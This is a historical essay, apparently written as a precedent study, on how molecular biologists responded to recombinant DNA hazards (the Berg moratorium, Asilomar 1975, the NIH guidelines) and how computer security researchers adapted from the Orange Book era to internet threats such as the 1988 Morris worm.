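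Pollack feared that the experiment could spread cancer. For that to happen, bacteria carrying the virus's genes would have to escape the laboratory, perhaps in the gut of someone who worked there. They would have to survive among the bacteria already in the gut or pass the genes to them. The genes would then have to get into human cells and make them cancerous. Nobody knew how likely any of these steps was. The first was plausible because many biologists still moved cultures by sucking them into a glass tube, with only a cotton plug between the liquid and their mouths.

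Berg saw no real danger at first, but he asked other scientists what they thought, and before the end of 1971 he suspended the plan to put SV40 genes into bacteria. Mertz had already told him she would not go on with it. As an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), she had taken a course that covered the possible medical, eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation, and Pollack's objection revived her doubts about where the work would lead. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that Berg never intended to put recombinant DNA into bacteria. That may be true of a related project in his laboratory, which aimed to carry bacterial genes into mammalian cells, but Mertz's project depended on putting recombinant DNA into bacteria.

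The laboratory continued to make recombinant molecules without putting them into living cells. In October 1971 David Jackson, a postdoctoral researcher, joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid carrying *E. coli* genes. According to Yi, this was the first DNA molecule made from two unrelated species. The method needed many enzymes and great skill, so few other laboratories could have copied it. In the spring of 1972 Mertz discovered that EcoRI leaves sticky ends when it cuts DNA, which made joining DNA easy. When someone at a meeting that August asked if she had gone on to clone the virus, she replied that she had destroyed the molecules in an autoclave, a steam steriliser.

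### Two years of discussion

By then the hazards were a common topic among molecular biologists. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a summer school in Sicily in July and August 1971 where Berg lectured on his hybrid molecules. About 80 people stayed up until midnight, drinking beer and arguing about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. In September 1972, some 50 biologists from 12 countries spent an evening of a workshop in Basel discussing the same subject.

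Berg had asked Pollack to help organise a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists attended it from 22 to 24 January 1973 at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast. They found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people, and the available records showed no unusual cancer rates among the millions who had received contaminated polio vaccine.

Biologists disagreed sharply about how much safety was worth. Francis Black of Yale thought five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research would save. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and now ran Cold Spring Harbor, replied that the dead could easily include people who had no part in the research and would get no credit for it. Berg called for caution and said that anything less would be playing Russian roulette with other people's health.

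The participants at this meeting had a chance to act on recombinant DNA but did not take it. Yi says the meeting concerned recombinant research on tumour viruses, but Fredrickson finds no mention of recombinant DNA experiments in its published proceedings. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist and one of the most cautious people in the field, left less worried about laboratory viruses than before.

Around the same time, Berg had his staff's blood tested for antibodies to SV40. All of them had antibodies, though none became ill. The ordinary virus had therefore already been getting from the bench into the people who worked there, which was the first step in Pollack's chain.

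### Boyer's talk and the moratorium

The trigger was a talk at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire, on Thursday 14 June 1973. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), reported that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used EcoRI to join two plasmids, each of which made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic, and had put the combined plasmid into *E. coli*. The bacteria copied it and resisted both drugs. Cohen had wanted to keep the work quiet until they published, and by one account Boyer had promised to say nothing.

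Someone in the audience exclaimed that biologists could now combine any DNA. That afternoon two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to let the conference discuss the hazards. On Friday morning, in about half an hour, the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee on the problem. They also voted, by a smaller majority, to publish the request. Singer and Söll's letter appeared in *Science* that September.

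The Academy was slow to respond. It passed the letter to a new division that had not yet met, and the division accepted Singer's suggestion that Berg lead the study. In January 1974 Berg decided to call a small planning meeting. In March Richard Roblin, a Harvard microbiologist preparing a lecture on bioethics, wrote to the Academy to ask what had happened on the matter, and was invited to the meeting as a result.

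By October 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into *E. coli*, and the bacteria copied the DNA and began transcribing it into RNA. Yi argues that this experiment led to the moratorium more than the plasmid work did. The experiment showed that biologists could clone genes from animals, and so perhaps genes for toxins or cancer.

Berg's group met at MIT on 17 April 1974, settled on its main recommendation that day, and announced it at a press conference on 18 July. In their published letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.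 Berg and his colleagues also advised caution with animal DNA in general, since much of it contains sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. They asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975.

The signers acknowledged in the letter that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they accepted that the pause might postpone or end some worthwhile research. Neither the letter nor any earlier document estimated how large the danger was.

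### Three years or thirteen months

The press conference came three years and three weeks after Pollack's telephone call and thirteen months after Boyer's talk. The two intervals can be used to support different views of how quickly biologists acted.

The case for measuring the response time from 1971 is that Pollack had already stated the danger clearly. He raised it directly with Berg, who later led the call for a moratorium, and dozens of leading biologists were discussing it within weeks. They could have tried to stop such experiments everywhere without waiting for Boyer's work.

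But in 1971 the danger came from only a handful of people. Berg later told Grace that most biologists had expected few laboratories ever to use the original method (*The Asilomar Conference*, 2015). The easy method surprised the field, and David Baltimore, who signed the letter and helped organise the 1975 conference, could not recall anyone predicting it. Berg's decision not to proceed, which took him less than six months, was therefore a nearly complete response to the danger as people then understood it, and a moratorium made sense only once many laboratories could do the work.

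On that reasoning, the best start date is somewhat earlier than Boyer's talk. In November 1972, Mertz and her colleague Ronald Davis reported in a leading journal that EcoRI and ligase could join any two pieces of DNA with the right cutting sites. Counting from their paper, the lag is 20 months. Boyer then showed that the joined molecules worked in living bacteria, and he told people who had the standing to react.

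Persuading people took very little of the thirteen months after his talk. The Gordon Conference took half an hour to act, and the MIT group took a day. Ten months passed between those meetings, mainly because the request had to go through the Academy, and drafting and review took another three months.

### Why the biologists could act together

Martin Rees, the British astronomer, suspects that the field's small size made voluntary agreement easier than it would be today, and events partly support him. The same few people met repeatedly, in Sicily, at Cold Spring Harbor, at the Gordon Conference and at Asilomar. Seven scientists could plan a worldwide pause at one meeting, and the 150 or so who came to Asilomar in 1975 included most of the leading figures. Scientists could also notice a breach, since a biologist who did a deferred experiment would have to publish it to get any credit.

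Having few scientists in a field does not alone guarantee cooperation. In 1971 Andrew Lewis had some unusual hybrid viruses that other laboratories wanted, and he asked them to promise to take precautions before he would share the viruses. Watson, whom Lewis had never met, listed ways to force him to hand them over. The NIH later adopted Lewis's idea and had recipients sign an agreement, but several broke it. The breaches took place inside private laboratories, where colleagues were less likely to see them.

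The organisers were eminent, and several had helped invent the technique. The letter's eleven signers included Berg, Boyer, Cohen and Davis. It described unpublished experiments by three of the signers, so they were hard to dismiss as outsiders who didn't understand the work or had nothing to lose by stopping it. However, their agreement was not entirely spontaneous. Nobody at the MIT meeting specialised in plasmids, and when Cohen found out about the meeting, he worried that the group would restrict his research but not its own. He threatened to write his own letter, and Berg then asked him to sign the group's.

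Funders' power to enforce rules mattered more for the later guidelines than for the moratorium. The NIH paid for most of the research in the United States and could refuse money to anyone who ignored its conditions. The French government's research agency used its grant reviews to impose a similar pause in the summer of 1974. American funders did not enforce the moratorium, yet Grace found no sign that anybody broke it. The power to withhold grants can't explain the decision to call for the pause and probably explains only part of the compliance.

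Fear of legislation and lawsuits also mattered mainly after July 1974. On the third evening of the 1975 conference, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained how courts might treat a university whose bacteria had harmed somebody, and mentioned that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the work. His talk frightened the audience, and Fredrickson thinks it strengthened their resolve to show that scientists could finish what they had started. The organisers spent that night writing a statement for a vote the next morning. Grace reports that both participants and critics name the wish to avoid outside regulation as a large motive for the conference. There is less evidence that this wish motivated the seven people at MIT, who gave up experiments before any legislator had asked them to.

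The biologists also had some preparation. In 1970 Singer had invited Berg to dinner with Leon Kass, a critic of the new biology. Kass followed up with written suggestions, including drawing attention to ethical problems by writing to a journal. Singer did this three years later, though nobody knows whether she had Kass in mind. Activists against the Vietnam War had also made scientists' responsibility for the use of their work a subject of debate on American campuses, including MIT. These influences help explain why a student's summer-school presentation led to an objection within days.

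### The conference of February 1975

The second Asilomar conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 90 scientists from the United States and 60 from 12 other countries attended. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they file no stories until the conference ended. The organisers had to decide whether to end the moratorium and, if so, on what terms.

Three working groups brought reports. The plasmid group, led by Richard Novick, had spent months on a long document that classified experiments by hazard and set precautions for each class. This was the first thorough analysis of the danger, and it came seven months after the call for a moratorium. The biologists did their analysis during the pause, whereas RAND had analysed the hydrogen bomb before anyone took action.

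Some of the audience disliked the result. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked members of Novick's group to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted that none had much experience with them. Watson, who had signed the July letter, called for ending the moratorium without adopting the group's restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

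Sydney Brenner, a South African biologist working in Cambridge, England, did most to keep the meeting from splitting. He asked if anyone believed that the work carried no hazard. He also led a session on biological containment, which meant using bacteria, viruses and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Until then the discussion had mainly been about physical containment, such as sealed rooms and filtered air. Biological containment gave biologists a way to resume experiments without first building expensive laboratories. That night, a group who worked on the virus lambda sketched a safer version of it.

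On the last morning Brenner proposed ending the pause and continuing the work with safeguards. Nearly everyone agreed. The conference then accepted two principles, which *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises. Researchers should build containment into the design of every experiment, and the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organisers' statement set several levels of precaution and advised against a small class of experiments.

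When Berg called the final vote, only four or five people voted against the statement. They included Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist and Nobel laureate. Cohen said he could not support a text whose final wording he had not seen.

The participants probably agreed less than the vote suggests. Anderson voted in favour but later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad" and said he had not had time to think the issues through. Cohen recalled that people with contrary views were afraid to speak, and Boyer remembered a week of shouting and accusations. Lewis, who wanted stricter limits than the rest of his working group, had written a minority report alone, arguing that nobody should put animal virus DNA into other organisms until biologists had safer carriers for it. The others had thought existing precautions for tumour viruses sufficient in most cases, but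 a day later they asked for biological as well as physical containment.

### Weapons, human genes and patents

Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and the use of the technique in weapons. Berg told Grace that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare, and that a debate on medical ethics would have crowded out the immediate problem. One working group still warned about military uses in its report and recommended a treaty to ban them.

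The limits affected who was invited. Ethan Signer, who had taught Mertz's course at MIT, offered to speak about eugenics and who should direct the research, but the organisers did not invite him. He belonged to Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. Several of its members sent the conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves, and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

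Baltimore and Berg think this narrow agenda made agreement possible, and they may well be right. A later attempt at a similar process for stem-cell research apparently failed because the main disagreements were moral. Asilomar therefore shows how quickly a field can agree on laboratory safety, but not that biologists could have agreed as quickly on the larger questions.

The commercial potential of recombinant DNA also went almost unmentioned. On 24 June 1974, less than a month before the moratorium call that he signed, Cohen had disclosed the cloning technique to Stanford's patent office as an invention. Stanford applied for a patent that November. Its licensing manager acknowledged in a memo that scientists might question the university's motives, since it was seeking a patent while telling others to go slow. Berg knew about the patent effort and feared that publicity would derail the safety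 talks. In the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), the organisers noted that the technique had no practical applications yet but would probably have important ones.

### The NIH guidelines and their revision

The new NIH advisory committee first met the day after the conference ended. It adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH issued permanent guidelines in the summer of 1976 (histories give June or July), after more than a year of drafting and a public hearing. The guidelines ranked containment on two scales, according to the National Library of Medicine.

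| Level | What the laboratory had to do |
|---|---|
| P1 | Follow standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | Take a few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
| P3 | Keep the whole laboratory under negative air pressure |
| P4 | Use airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving, as for the most dangerous known pathogens |
| EK1 | Use K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to settle in the human bowel |
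| EK2 | Use altered K-12, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside |
| EK3 | Use an EK2 strain that researchers have also tested by feeding it to animals |

Each experiment had to meet a level on both scales. This was a burden for "shotgun" experiments, in which a biologist cuts up all of an animal's DNA and clones the pieces without knowing what is on them. At Asilomar, the working group on animal DNA had put every such experiment in its highest hazard class, and few laboratories had the facilities that class required.

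Companies had no legal duty to follow the NIH guidelines, but Grace's sources say that they followed them more carefully than universities did, because they feared liability and could afford the equipment. Academics did not always comply. Yi describes a 1977 incident at UCSF, where scientists were racing to clone the insulin gene. A postdoctoral researcher used a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified, apparently because he did not know the difference.

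The NIH had designed the guidelines to be revised as evidence came in. The most important evidence concerned K-12. Anderson and another British scientist had told the Asilomar conference that the strain seldom passed plasmids to other gut bacteria, and they published their results in June 1975. In 1977, participants at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 had no serious prospect of becoming a dangerous pathogen. Fredrickson dates the first substantial relaxation to the end of 1978. The committee kept loosening the rules, and Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that most recombinant DNA experiments were no longer regulated.

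Biologists took thirteen months after Boyer's talk to ask for restrictions, and the NIH took three and a half years after the K-12 papers to ease them substantially. Some of that time was spent gathering better evidence. But Congress and several cities were debating much harsher controls in 1977, so it was politically awkward for the NIH to announce that year that the work was safe.

The table gives the main lags in months, with July 1976 as the date of the guidelines.

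| Start date | First warning (Pollack, June 1971) | Joint action (moratorium call, July 1974) | First full analysis (Novick's group, Feb 1975) | Rules (NIH guidelines, July 1976) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conception (Lobban's proposal, Nov 1969) | 19 | 56 | 63 | 80 |
| Pollack's objection (June 1971) | 0 | 37 | 44 | 61 |
| Feasibility known to insiders (Jackson's hybrid, Oct 1971) | −4 | 33 | 40 | 57 |
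| Public demonstration (Boyer's talk, June 1973) | −24 | 13 | 20 | 37 |

Boyer spoke to a closed audience of specialists. Under a stricter definition of "public", the count would start from his and Cohen's paper of November 1973, and every figure in the last row would be five months shorter. If wide use begins with a product on the market, all these responses came years before it, since American regulators approved the first medicine made with recombinant DNA, human insulin from *E. coli*, in 1982. The table leaves out reorientation because the hazards never became the main subject of molecular biology. Most of the people who worked on the hazards in 1975 soon went back to using the technique.

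### Foresight, overreaction or self-government

Admirers of Asilomar point out that scientists gave up promising experiments before anyone had been harmed. Berg believes the scientists' openness earned the public's trust. The National Library of Medicine credits the guidelines with letting research proceed safely while leaving scientists considerable freedom. Many chemists and biochemists had also entered the field with little training in handling microbes, and they learned basic safety from the guidelines. Given the antibodies in Berg's own staff, this was valuable whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous.

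Trust was harder to gain than Berg suggests. Fredrickson describes about five years of anger after the conference, with hearings, lawsuits and proposed bans.

The Asilomar participants also showed little foresight; they reacted quickly to a danger that had already arrived. Grace, who studied Asilomar as a possible precedent for preparing for advanced AI, looked for signs that they were trying to prevent dangers far in the future and found almost none. Baltimore told her that they had spent little time on anything more than about five years away, because experiments that were already possible kept them busy. Pollack arguably showed more foresight, since he objected before the first hybrid molecule existed.

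The claim that the scientists overreacted rests mainly on the fact that the feared organisms never appeared. Fredrickson rejects this as evidence because nobody at the conference could have known they wouldn't. Grace adds that a small chance of catastrophe can justify precautions even when the most likely outcome is that nothing happens. Whether the scientists should have known better is disputed, and she found no decisive argument either way.

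The charge is stronger against the later rules than against the moratorium. In July 1974 almost nobody had data, and the pause lasted seven months and covered only certain experiments. Results on K-12 had been published by the summer of 1975, yet the strict rules that followed stayed in place for more than two years. Anderson's complaint about expertise is also relevant, because more specialists in infectious disease might have told the conference early on which scenarios to drop, and might also have improved the precautions. According to Grace, the weakened bacteria that biologists developed for safety turned out to be hardier than their designers believed, so they would have provided less protection than planned if the hazard had been real.

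Other critics argue that Asilomar mainly protected scientists' right to govern themselves. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, objects that Berg chose the participants, that specialists in public health and the environment were largely missing, and that the organisers controlled the agenda and the final text. The people who set the limits also had the most to gain from continuing the research. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that biologists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if the experiment had been his.

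The critics are right that biologists wanted to keep control of their research, and Fredrickson more or less grants this when he calls the belief in scientific autonomy the central theme of the dispute. But that motive does not show that their precautions were insincere. It gave them a reason to act early and visibly, before legislators did, and so probably helped speed their response. It also gave them a reason to define the danger narrowly, as something laboratory rules could fix. No federal bill to control the research became law.

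Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, stopped some recombinant DNA research in 1976 and appointed a review board made up mostly of nonscientists. The board let the work resume under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

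## Computer security researchers and the internet, 1970 to 2005

Computer security researchers had an earlier programme of hazard research to abandon when the internet arrived, whereas molecular biologists had none when recombinant DNA arrived. Since the late 1960s the US Department of Defense had paid computer security researchers to work mainly on the problem of keeping secrets on a computer shared by many people. By 1983 they had a theory, published criteria, and a government centre that tested products against those criteria. The internet then made different problems urgent.

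### Secrets on a shared computer

In the early 1960s most computers ran one job at a time in a locked room, and their owners relied on guards and background checks to protect the data. Time-sharing ended this arrangement by letting many people use one machine at once from separate terminals. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls working on an experimental time-sharing system in Santa Monica in 1965. When he and his colleagues could not find room for their programs, they wrote a small one called CANCER that took over the operating system and moved other users' work out of the way. Nothing in the hardware could stop them, and the staff attributed it to college kids having fun.

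Military users had more to lose from a security breach. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes two requests that Air Force engineers received around 1970. The Military Airlift Command wanted to plan occasional classified missions on a computer that people without clearances also used. An Air Force data centre in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would run on Top Secret data.

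A Department of Defense task force on computer security, led by Willis Ware of RAND, concluded in its 1970 report that no existing technology, including ordinary commercial software, could protect classified information on a system open to uncleared users. The department classified the report, so few people outside the military read it before RAND reissued it openly in 1979.

In 1972 a second panel, under James Anderson and Ted Glaser, estimated that the lack of secure shared computers was costing the Air Force 100 million dollars a year. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which would check every attempt to reach information against the security policy. No other program could tamper with the monitor, and it would be small and simple enough to analyse and test completely. If it worked, errors elsewhere in the system could not leak secrets, so engineers would not have to get millions of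 instructions right.

Two researchers at MITRE, a non-profit research corporation that advised the Air Force, expressed the policy mathematically. Their Bell–LaPadula model has two main rules. Let L(s) be the clearance of a program s, which it takes from its user, and L(o) the classification of a file o. Then

s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o)

s may write to o only if L(o) ≥ L(s)

The first rule stops a user with a Secret clearance from reading a Top Secret file. The second stops a program from copying Top Secret material into a Secret file, even when the user is unaware of the attempt. Researchers call these controls mandatory because users cannot waive them. Under discretionary controls, the owner of a file decides who else may see it.

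Rules of this kind were awkward in practice. ADEPT-50, an earlier system that Schaefer helped to model, gave each new file the highest classification of any file its author had opened in that session, and restricted it to people who had access to all of those files. Authors were soon producing documents that none of their colleagues could open.

### The Orange Book

The Air Force tried to build a full version of Anderson's design on top of Multics, a time-sharing system from MIT, but the project's funding collapsed in 1976. Defense officials then decided to publish criteria and test the products that computer companies already sold, instead of paying contractors to build secure systems. In 1981 the Defense Department opened a testing centre at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. The centre published its criteria in August 1983, and they became a department-wide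 standard in December 1985. People called the volume the Orange Book, after the colour of its cover.

| Class | What a product had to offer |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing (it had failed to reach a higher class) |
| C1 | Users can decide who else sees their files |
| C2 | The system also holds each user accountable and keeps a record of security events |
| B1 | Files carry classification labels, and mandatory controls apply to them |
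| B2 | Mandatory controls cover everything users can reach, and the makers search for hidden channels that could leak information |
| B3 | A small, well-structured core meets Anderson's conditions |
| A1 | The makers also specify the design formally and verify that it follows the security policy |

The centre's staff expected companies to reach C2 quickly, add labels to reach B1 and then move on to higher ratings. They called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". They also expected banks and manufacturers to want the same controls as the Air Force did.

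### Why the internet broke the assumptions

The ARPANET was the research network of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). On 1 January 1983, eight months before the Orange Book came out, its managers switched it to TCP/IP, the rules for exchanging data that the internet still uses. Any network that followed these rules could then join.

According to Schaefer, the Orange Book's classes were explicitly for standalone computers. Each computer had one owner who set the policy, knew every user's clearance and controlled physical access to it. The internet had thousands of owners, and none of them could set a policy for the rest. A message might come from a stranger, or from a colleague's machine that a stranger had taken over.

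Attacks over the internet could also cause a different kind of harm. *Computers at Risk* (1991), a National Research Council report, listed three security needs: confidentiality (controlling who reads information), integrity (ensuring that only authorised people change it), and availability (ensuring that the system works when people need it). The Orange Book dealt mainly with confidentiality, but an attacker on the internet might only want to take over a machine or stop it working.

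Most of the machines at risk ran Unix. After Bell Labs withdrew from helping to develop Multics, the military researchers' favourite system, some of its staff wrote Unix as a much simpler system for their own laboratory. By Schaefer's account, they left out controls on access to files because nobody there seemed to need them. Orman (2003) reports in *The Morris Worm* that Unix was the first operating system with internet services built in and that thousands of machines ran it or its descendants by 1988.

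The field's delay could be measured from three dates. The 1983 switch to new protocols is the best match for a public demonstration, since anyone who followed computing could see that they worked. The Web brought wide use between 1993, when the first popular graphical browser appeared, and 1995, when companies were rushing to open sites. The computer worm of November 1988, where many accounts start, was a trigger event, and researchers already knew about the danger by then.

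Ware's group listed the weak points of computer networks in 1970, including wiretaps and subtle changes to software. They were thinking mostly of terminals connected to a central computer. In a Bell Labs technical report in February 1985, Robert Tappan Morris described a weakness in TCP. During the 1980s Fred Cohen, a doctoral student, showed how quickly a computer virus could spread among people who shared software.

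The testing centre responded to networks in 1987 with the *Trusted Network Interpretation*, a companion to the Orange Book. It applied the Orange Book's classes mainly by treating a network as one large system with one authority in charge of security. This could work for a military network, but the internet had no such authority. Schaefer and several colleagues had opposed publication because researchers knew far less about building secure networks than secure operating systems. The centre published its network criteria only four years after the switch to TCP/IP, but they were designed for a kind of network that most internet users did not have.

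The Defense Department also protected itself more directly by moving its own users onto a separate network, Milnet, which connected to the internet at only a handful of points. Engineers had planned to limit what could pass through these points, but according to Orman, none of them had any controls in 1988.

### The worm of November 1988

Morris was a graduate student at Cornell by 1988. On the evening of 2 November he released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. The worm got into computers by exploiting flaws in two common Unix network programs, guessing passwords, and using lists of other machines that a computer's owners had set it to trust.

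Morris apparently wanted the worm to spread everywhere unnoticed. But its check for existing copies worked badly, and some machines ran a hundred or more. By the next morning computers had become extremely slow and much of the internet's email had stopped.

Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. Orman says it infected at least one in 20 of those on the internet. Eugene Spafford, who analysed the worm at Purdue University in Indiana and later founded the security research centre CERIAS, recalls in its *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023) that the internet probably had fewer than 100,000 machines. Together these figures suggest a minimum of somewhat under 5,000. The most often repeated number, 6,000, comes from a guess at the time that the internet had 60,000 machines and that the worm had reached a tenth of them. A better count would have been difficult because administrators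 had no central office to which they could report infections and, as Orman notes, even uninfected machines suffered from the repeated attempts to get in.

The people who ran the machines responded to the 1988 Morris worm within hours. In *An Interview with Eugene H. Spafford* (Yost, 2013), Spafford describes setting up a mailing list called "phage" so they could share information. Programmers at Berkeley published a fix that stopped the worm in some cases but not all, and a group at Purdue then published a fix that worked in every case. Over the following days, Spafford took the worm's code apart and wrote a full analysis. Purdue mailed more than 1,900 paper copies of it in six months.

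On 8 November the Orange Book's testing centre brought government and university researchers together to review the attack. Their first recommendation was a central office to coordinate responses, and by early December DARPA had set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports of attacks and warn other sites. This response is the closest thing to joint action in this history. CERT gave administrators a place to get help in the next emergency, but it mainly dealt with security holes after somebody had found them, so it could not replace research into designs with fewer holes.

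### A career with no future

When the Morris worm struck, Spafford was a software testing specialist at Purdue who worked on security on the side. In Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20*, he says his advisers had told him there was "no future in applied computer security research". He told Yost that in the early and mid-1980s everyone said security could be an academic career only for people who worked on cryptography or on formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification.

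The advice had some logic. Theorists had shown that testing can never find every flaw. During the Cold War, the government wanted systems that no Soviet spy could penetrate, and the people who worked on proofs said only their approach could deliver them. According to Spafford, they therefore got the money and the attention. Route Fifty's *Purdue forges top cyber research center* (2011) instead attributes the lack of academic interest to mathematicians having shown that complete security was impossible. The two explanations share the assumption that anything short of complete security was not worth a researcher's time.

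The worm did not immediately change this. In about 1992 Spafford and a student, Gene Kim, submitted a paper to the field's leading academic conference on Tripwire, a program that warns administrators when someone has altered their files. He remembers the reviewers writing that the program existed and worked, and asking why anyone would submit it to their conference. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American computer science, had no real programme for security research in the 1990s. Spafford started a security laboratory at Purdue, COAST, in 1991 or 1992 with money from companies such as Sun Microsystems. In 1998 he told a congressional committee that American universities were producing about three PhDs a year in the field, two of whom left the country.

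Spafford built his career on the practical approach that the theorists had neglected, and he was recalling these events up to 35 years later. But the testing centre's own records also show that it did not change direction. NIST's entry for the 1985 standard lists the centre's later handbooks. Those published in the year after the worm covered the distribution of trusted systems, formal verification, facility management and a questionnaire for product evaluations. The centre had no doubt planned most of them before the worm.

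By Lipner's count, the centre completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions. Only 15 were at B2 or above. The centre was busiest in 1994 and 1995, when it completed 28 evaluations and the Web was making the standalone computer a poor model of the risk.

### From known weakness to common remedy

Some researchers had begun working on the new problems well before then. In *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* (Bellovin, 1989), Steven Bellovin of Bell Labs suggested defences against flaws in the internet's communication rules, which would remain however correctly a programmer followed those rules. This was a serious problem for anyone who hoped to secure the internet through formal proof, because a program can match its specification and still be unsafe if the specification is flawed.

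Bellovin explains in *A Look Back at “Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite”* that his original paper excluded programming errors, a kind of flaw the worm had partly relied on. Researchers therefore needed at least two new lines of work, one on protocols and one on ordinary software.

One of the flaws described in Bellovin's paper was the weakness that Morris had found in 1985. When two computers exchange data over TCP, they number it. On some systems these numbers were so predictable that an attacker could guess them and impersonate a trusted machine. In *More on the new CERT advisory* (Bellovin, 1995), Bellovin explained that a warning CERT had just issued concerned this weakness. The official warning came ten years after Morris's technical report. A good remedy followed in 1996. In 2001 Network World reported that a consulting company was again announcing the problem, which should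 have disappeared long before.

Firewalls came into use much faster. A firewall is a machine or program that stands between a local network and the internet and lets only certain traffic through. Orman reports that by 1988 some large sites had begun sending all their traffic through a single gateway to shield the less secure machines behind it. A few of these gateways stopped the worm because they lacked a tool it needed to copy itself. Companies could buy firewalls from the early 1990s, and most large organisations had one by the end of the decade. An administrator could install a firewall without waiting for anyone to rewrite Unix or TCP, and the site that paid for it got the benefit.

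Memory errors have the longest history. Many programs set aside a fixed amount of space for incoming data but do not check that the data fits. The excess can overwrite other parts of memory, which may let an attacker take control. Anderson's panel described such an error in 1972. *The Future of Internet Security* (Bellovin, 2007), a talk that opens with the worm and another attack of the late 1980s, includes a slide titled "These Attacks Weren't New". It then describes a 1980 lecture in which the British computer scientist Tony Hoare complained that programming language designers were still leaving out automatic checks that his own team had provided in the 1960s.

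Unix programmers mostly wrote in C, which lacks those checks. Rewriting all their programs in a safer language would have been very expensive. In 1998 researchers published StackGuard, which let programmers add a partial defence by recompiling their existing C programs. Microsoft brought similar protection to many more people in 2004 with a major update to Windows XP. These defences make the errors harder to exploit but do not remove them, and Spafford complained in 2023 that organisations were still writing new software in C.

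Bellovin also recommended encryption in 1989. Netscape, which made the leading Web browser, introduced encrypted connections in 1994 and 1995, using the kind of public-key cryptography that cryptographers are now replacing because of quantum computers. Online shops adopted encryption almost at once because customers were nervous about typing in their card numbers. The owners of other sites saw little reason to pay for it, and encrypted pages did not become the majority until about 2017.

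The domain name system translates names, such as Web addresses, into the numbers that computers use. Bellovin warned in 1989 that attackers could abuse it to redirect traffic. In 1990 he wrote a paper on how serious the problem was, but he withheld it until 1995 because no defence was ready. Looking back in *TCP/IP Security Retrospective* (Bellovin, 2004), he judged the problems "Even Worse Than I Said". Engineers published a remedy, DNSSEC, in 1997. It adds digital signatures so that a computer can check where an answer came from. The first versions did not work on a large scale, and a usable one came out only in 2005. Operators signed the top level of the system in 2010, and many domains still have no signature.

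The table shows how long each remedy took. Several of the later dates are approximate because adoption was gradual.

| Weakness | Known by | Remedy proposed | Remedy in common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable numbering in TCP | 1985 | 1989, with a better version in 1996 | After 2001 in some products |
| Insecure machines open to the internet | 1988 | By 1988 (gateways) | Late 1990s in companies, 2004 on home computers |
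| Unchecked use of memory | 1972 | 1960s in new languages, 1998 for existing C programs | About 2004, in part |
| Readable traffic | 1970 | 1995 for the Web | Late 1990s for payments, about 2017 for most pages |
| Forged answers from the naming system | 1989 | 1997, with a usable version in 2005 | Still incomplete |

How quickly a defence was adopted had little to do with how early the weakness was known. Firewalls and encrypted payments spread within about a decade because one organisation could adopt them alone and benefit immediately. DNSSEC helps only if the owner of a domain name signs it and the computer looking it up checks the signature, so neither side gains much by going first.

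### Microsoft's change of policy

By the late 1990s most people reached the internet through Microsoft's software, and the company's priorities mattered more than those of any research group. Spafford described his frustration with the industry in *The NCSS Award*, a speech on CERIAS's site. About ten years earlier, researchers had discussed the danger of macros, small programs inside documents, and had developed ways to keep viruses from using them. The companies whose software was at risk did not come to the researchers' conferences. When researchers asked why, they were told that viruses were not the companies' problem.

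Melissa, a macro virus that spread by email, disrupted companies around the world in 1999. Two worms, Code Red and Nimda, attacked Microsoft software in the summer and autumn of 2001. In a January 2002 memo, Bill Gates told Microsoft employees to choose fixing security problems over adding features when they could not do both. The company stopped most work on Windows for about two months to train its programmers and review their code. The results took longer to reach customers. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier, because many customers had not installed the fix. The Windows XP update of August 2004 turned on a firewall by default.

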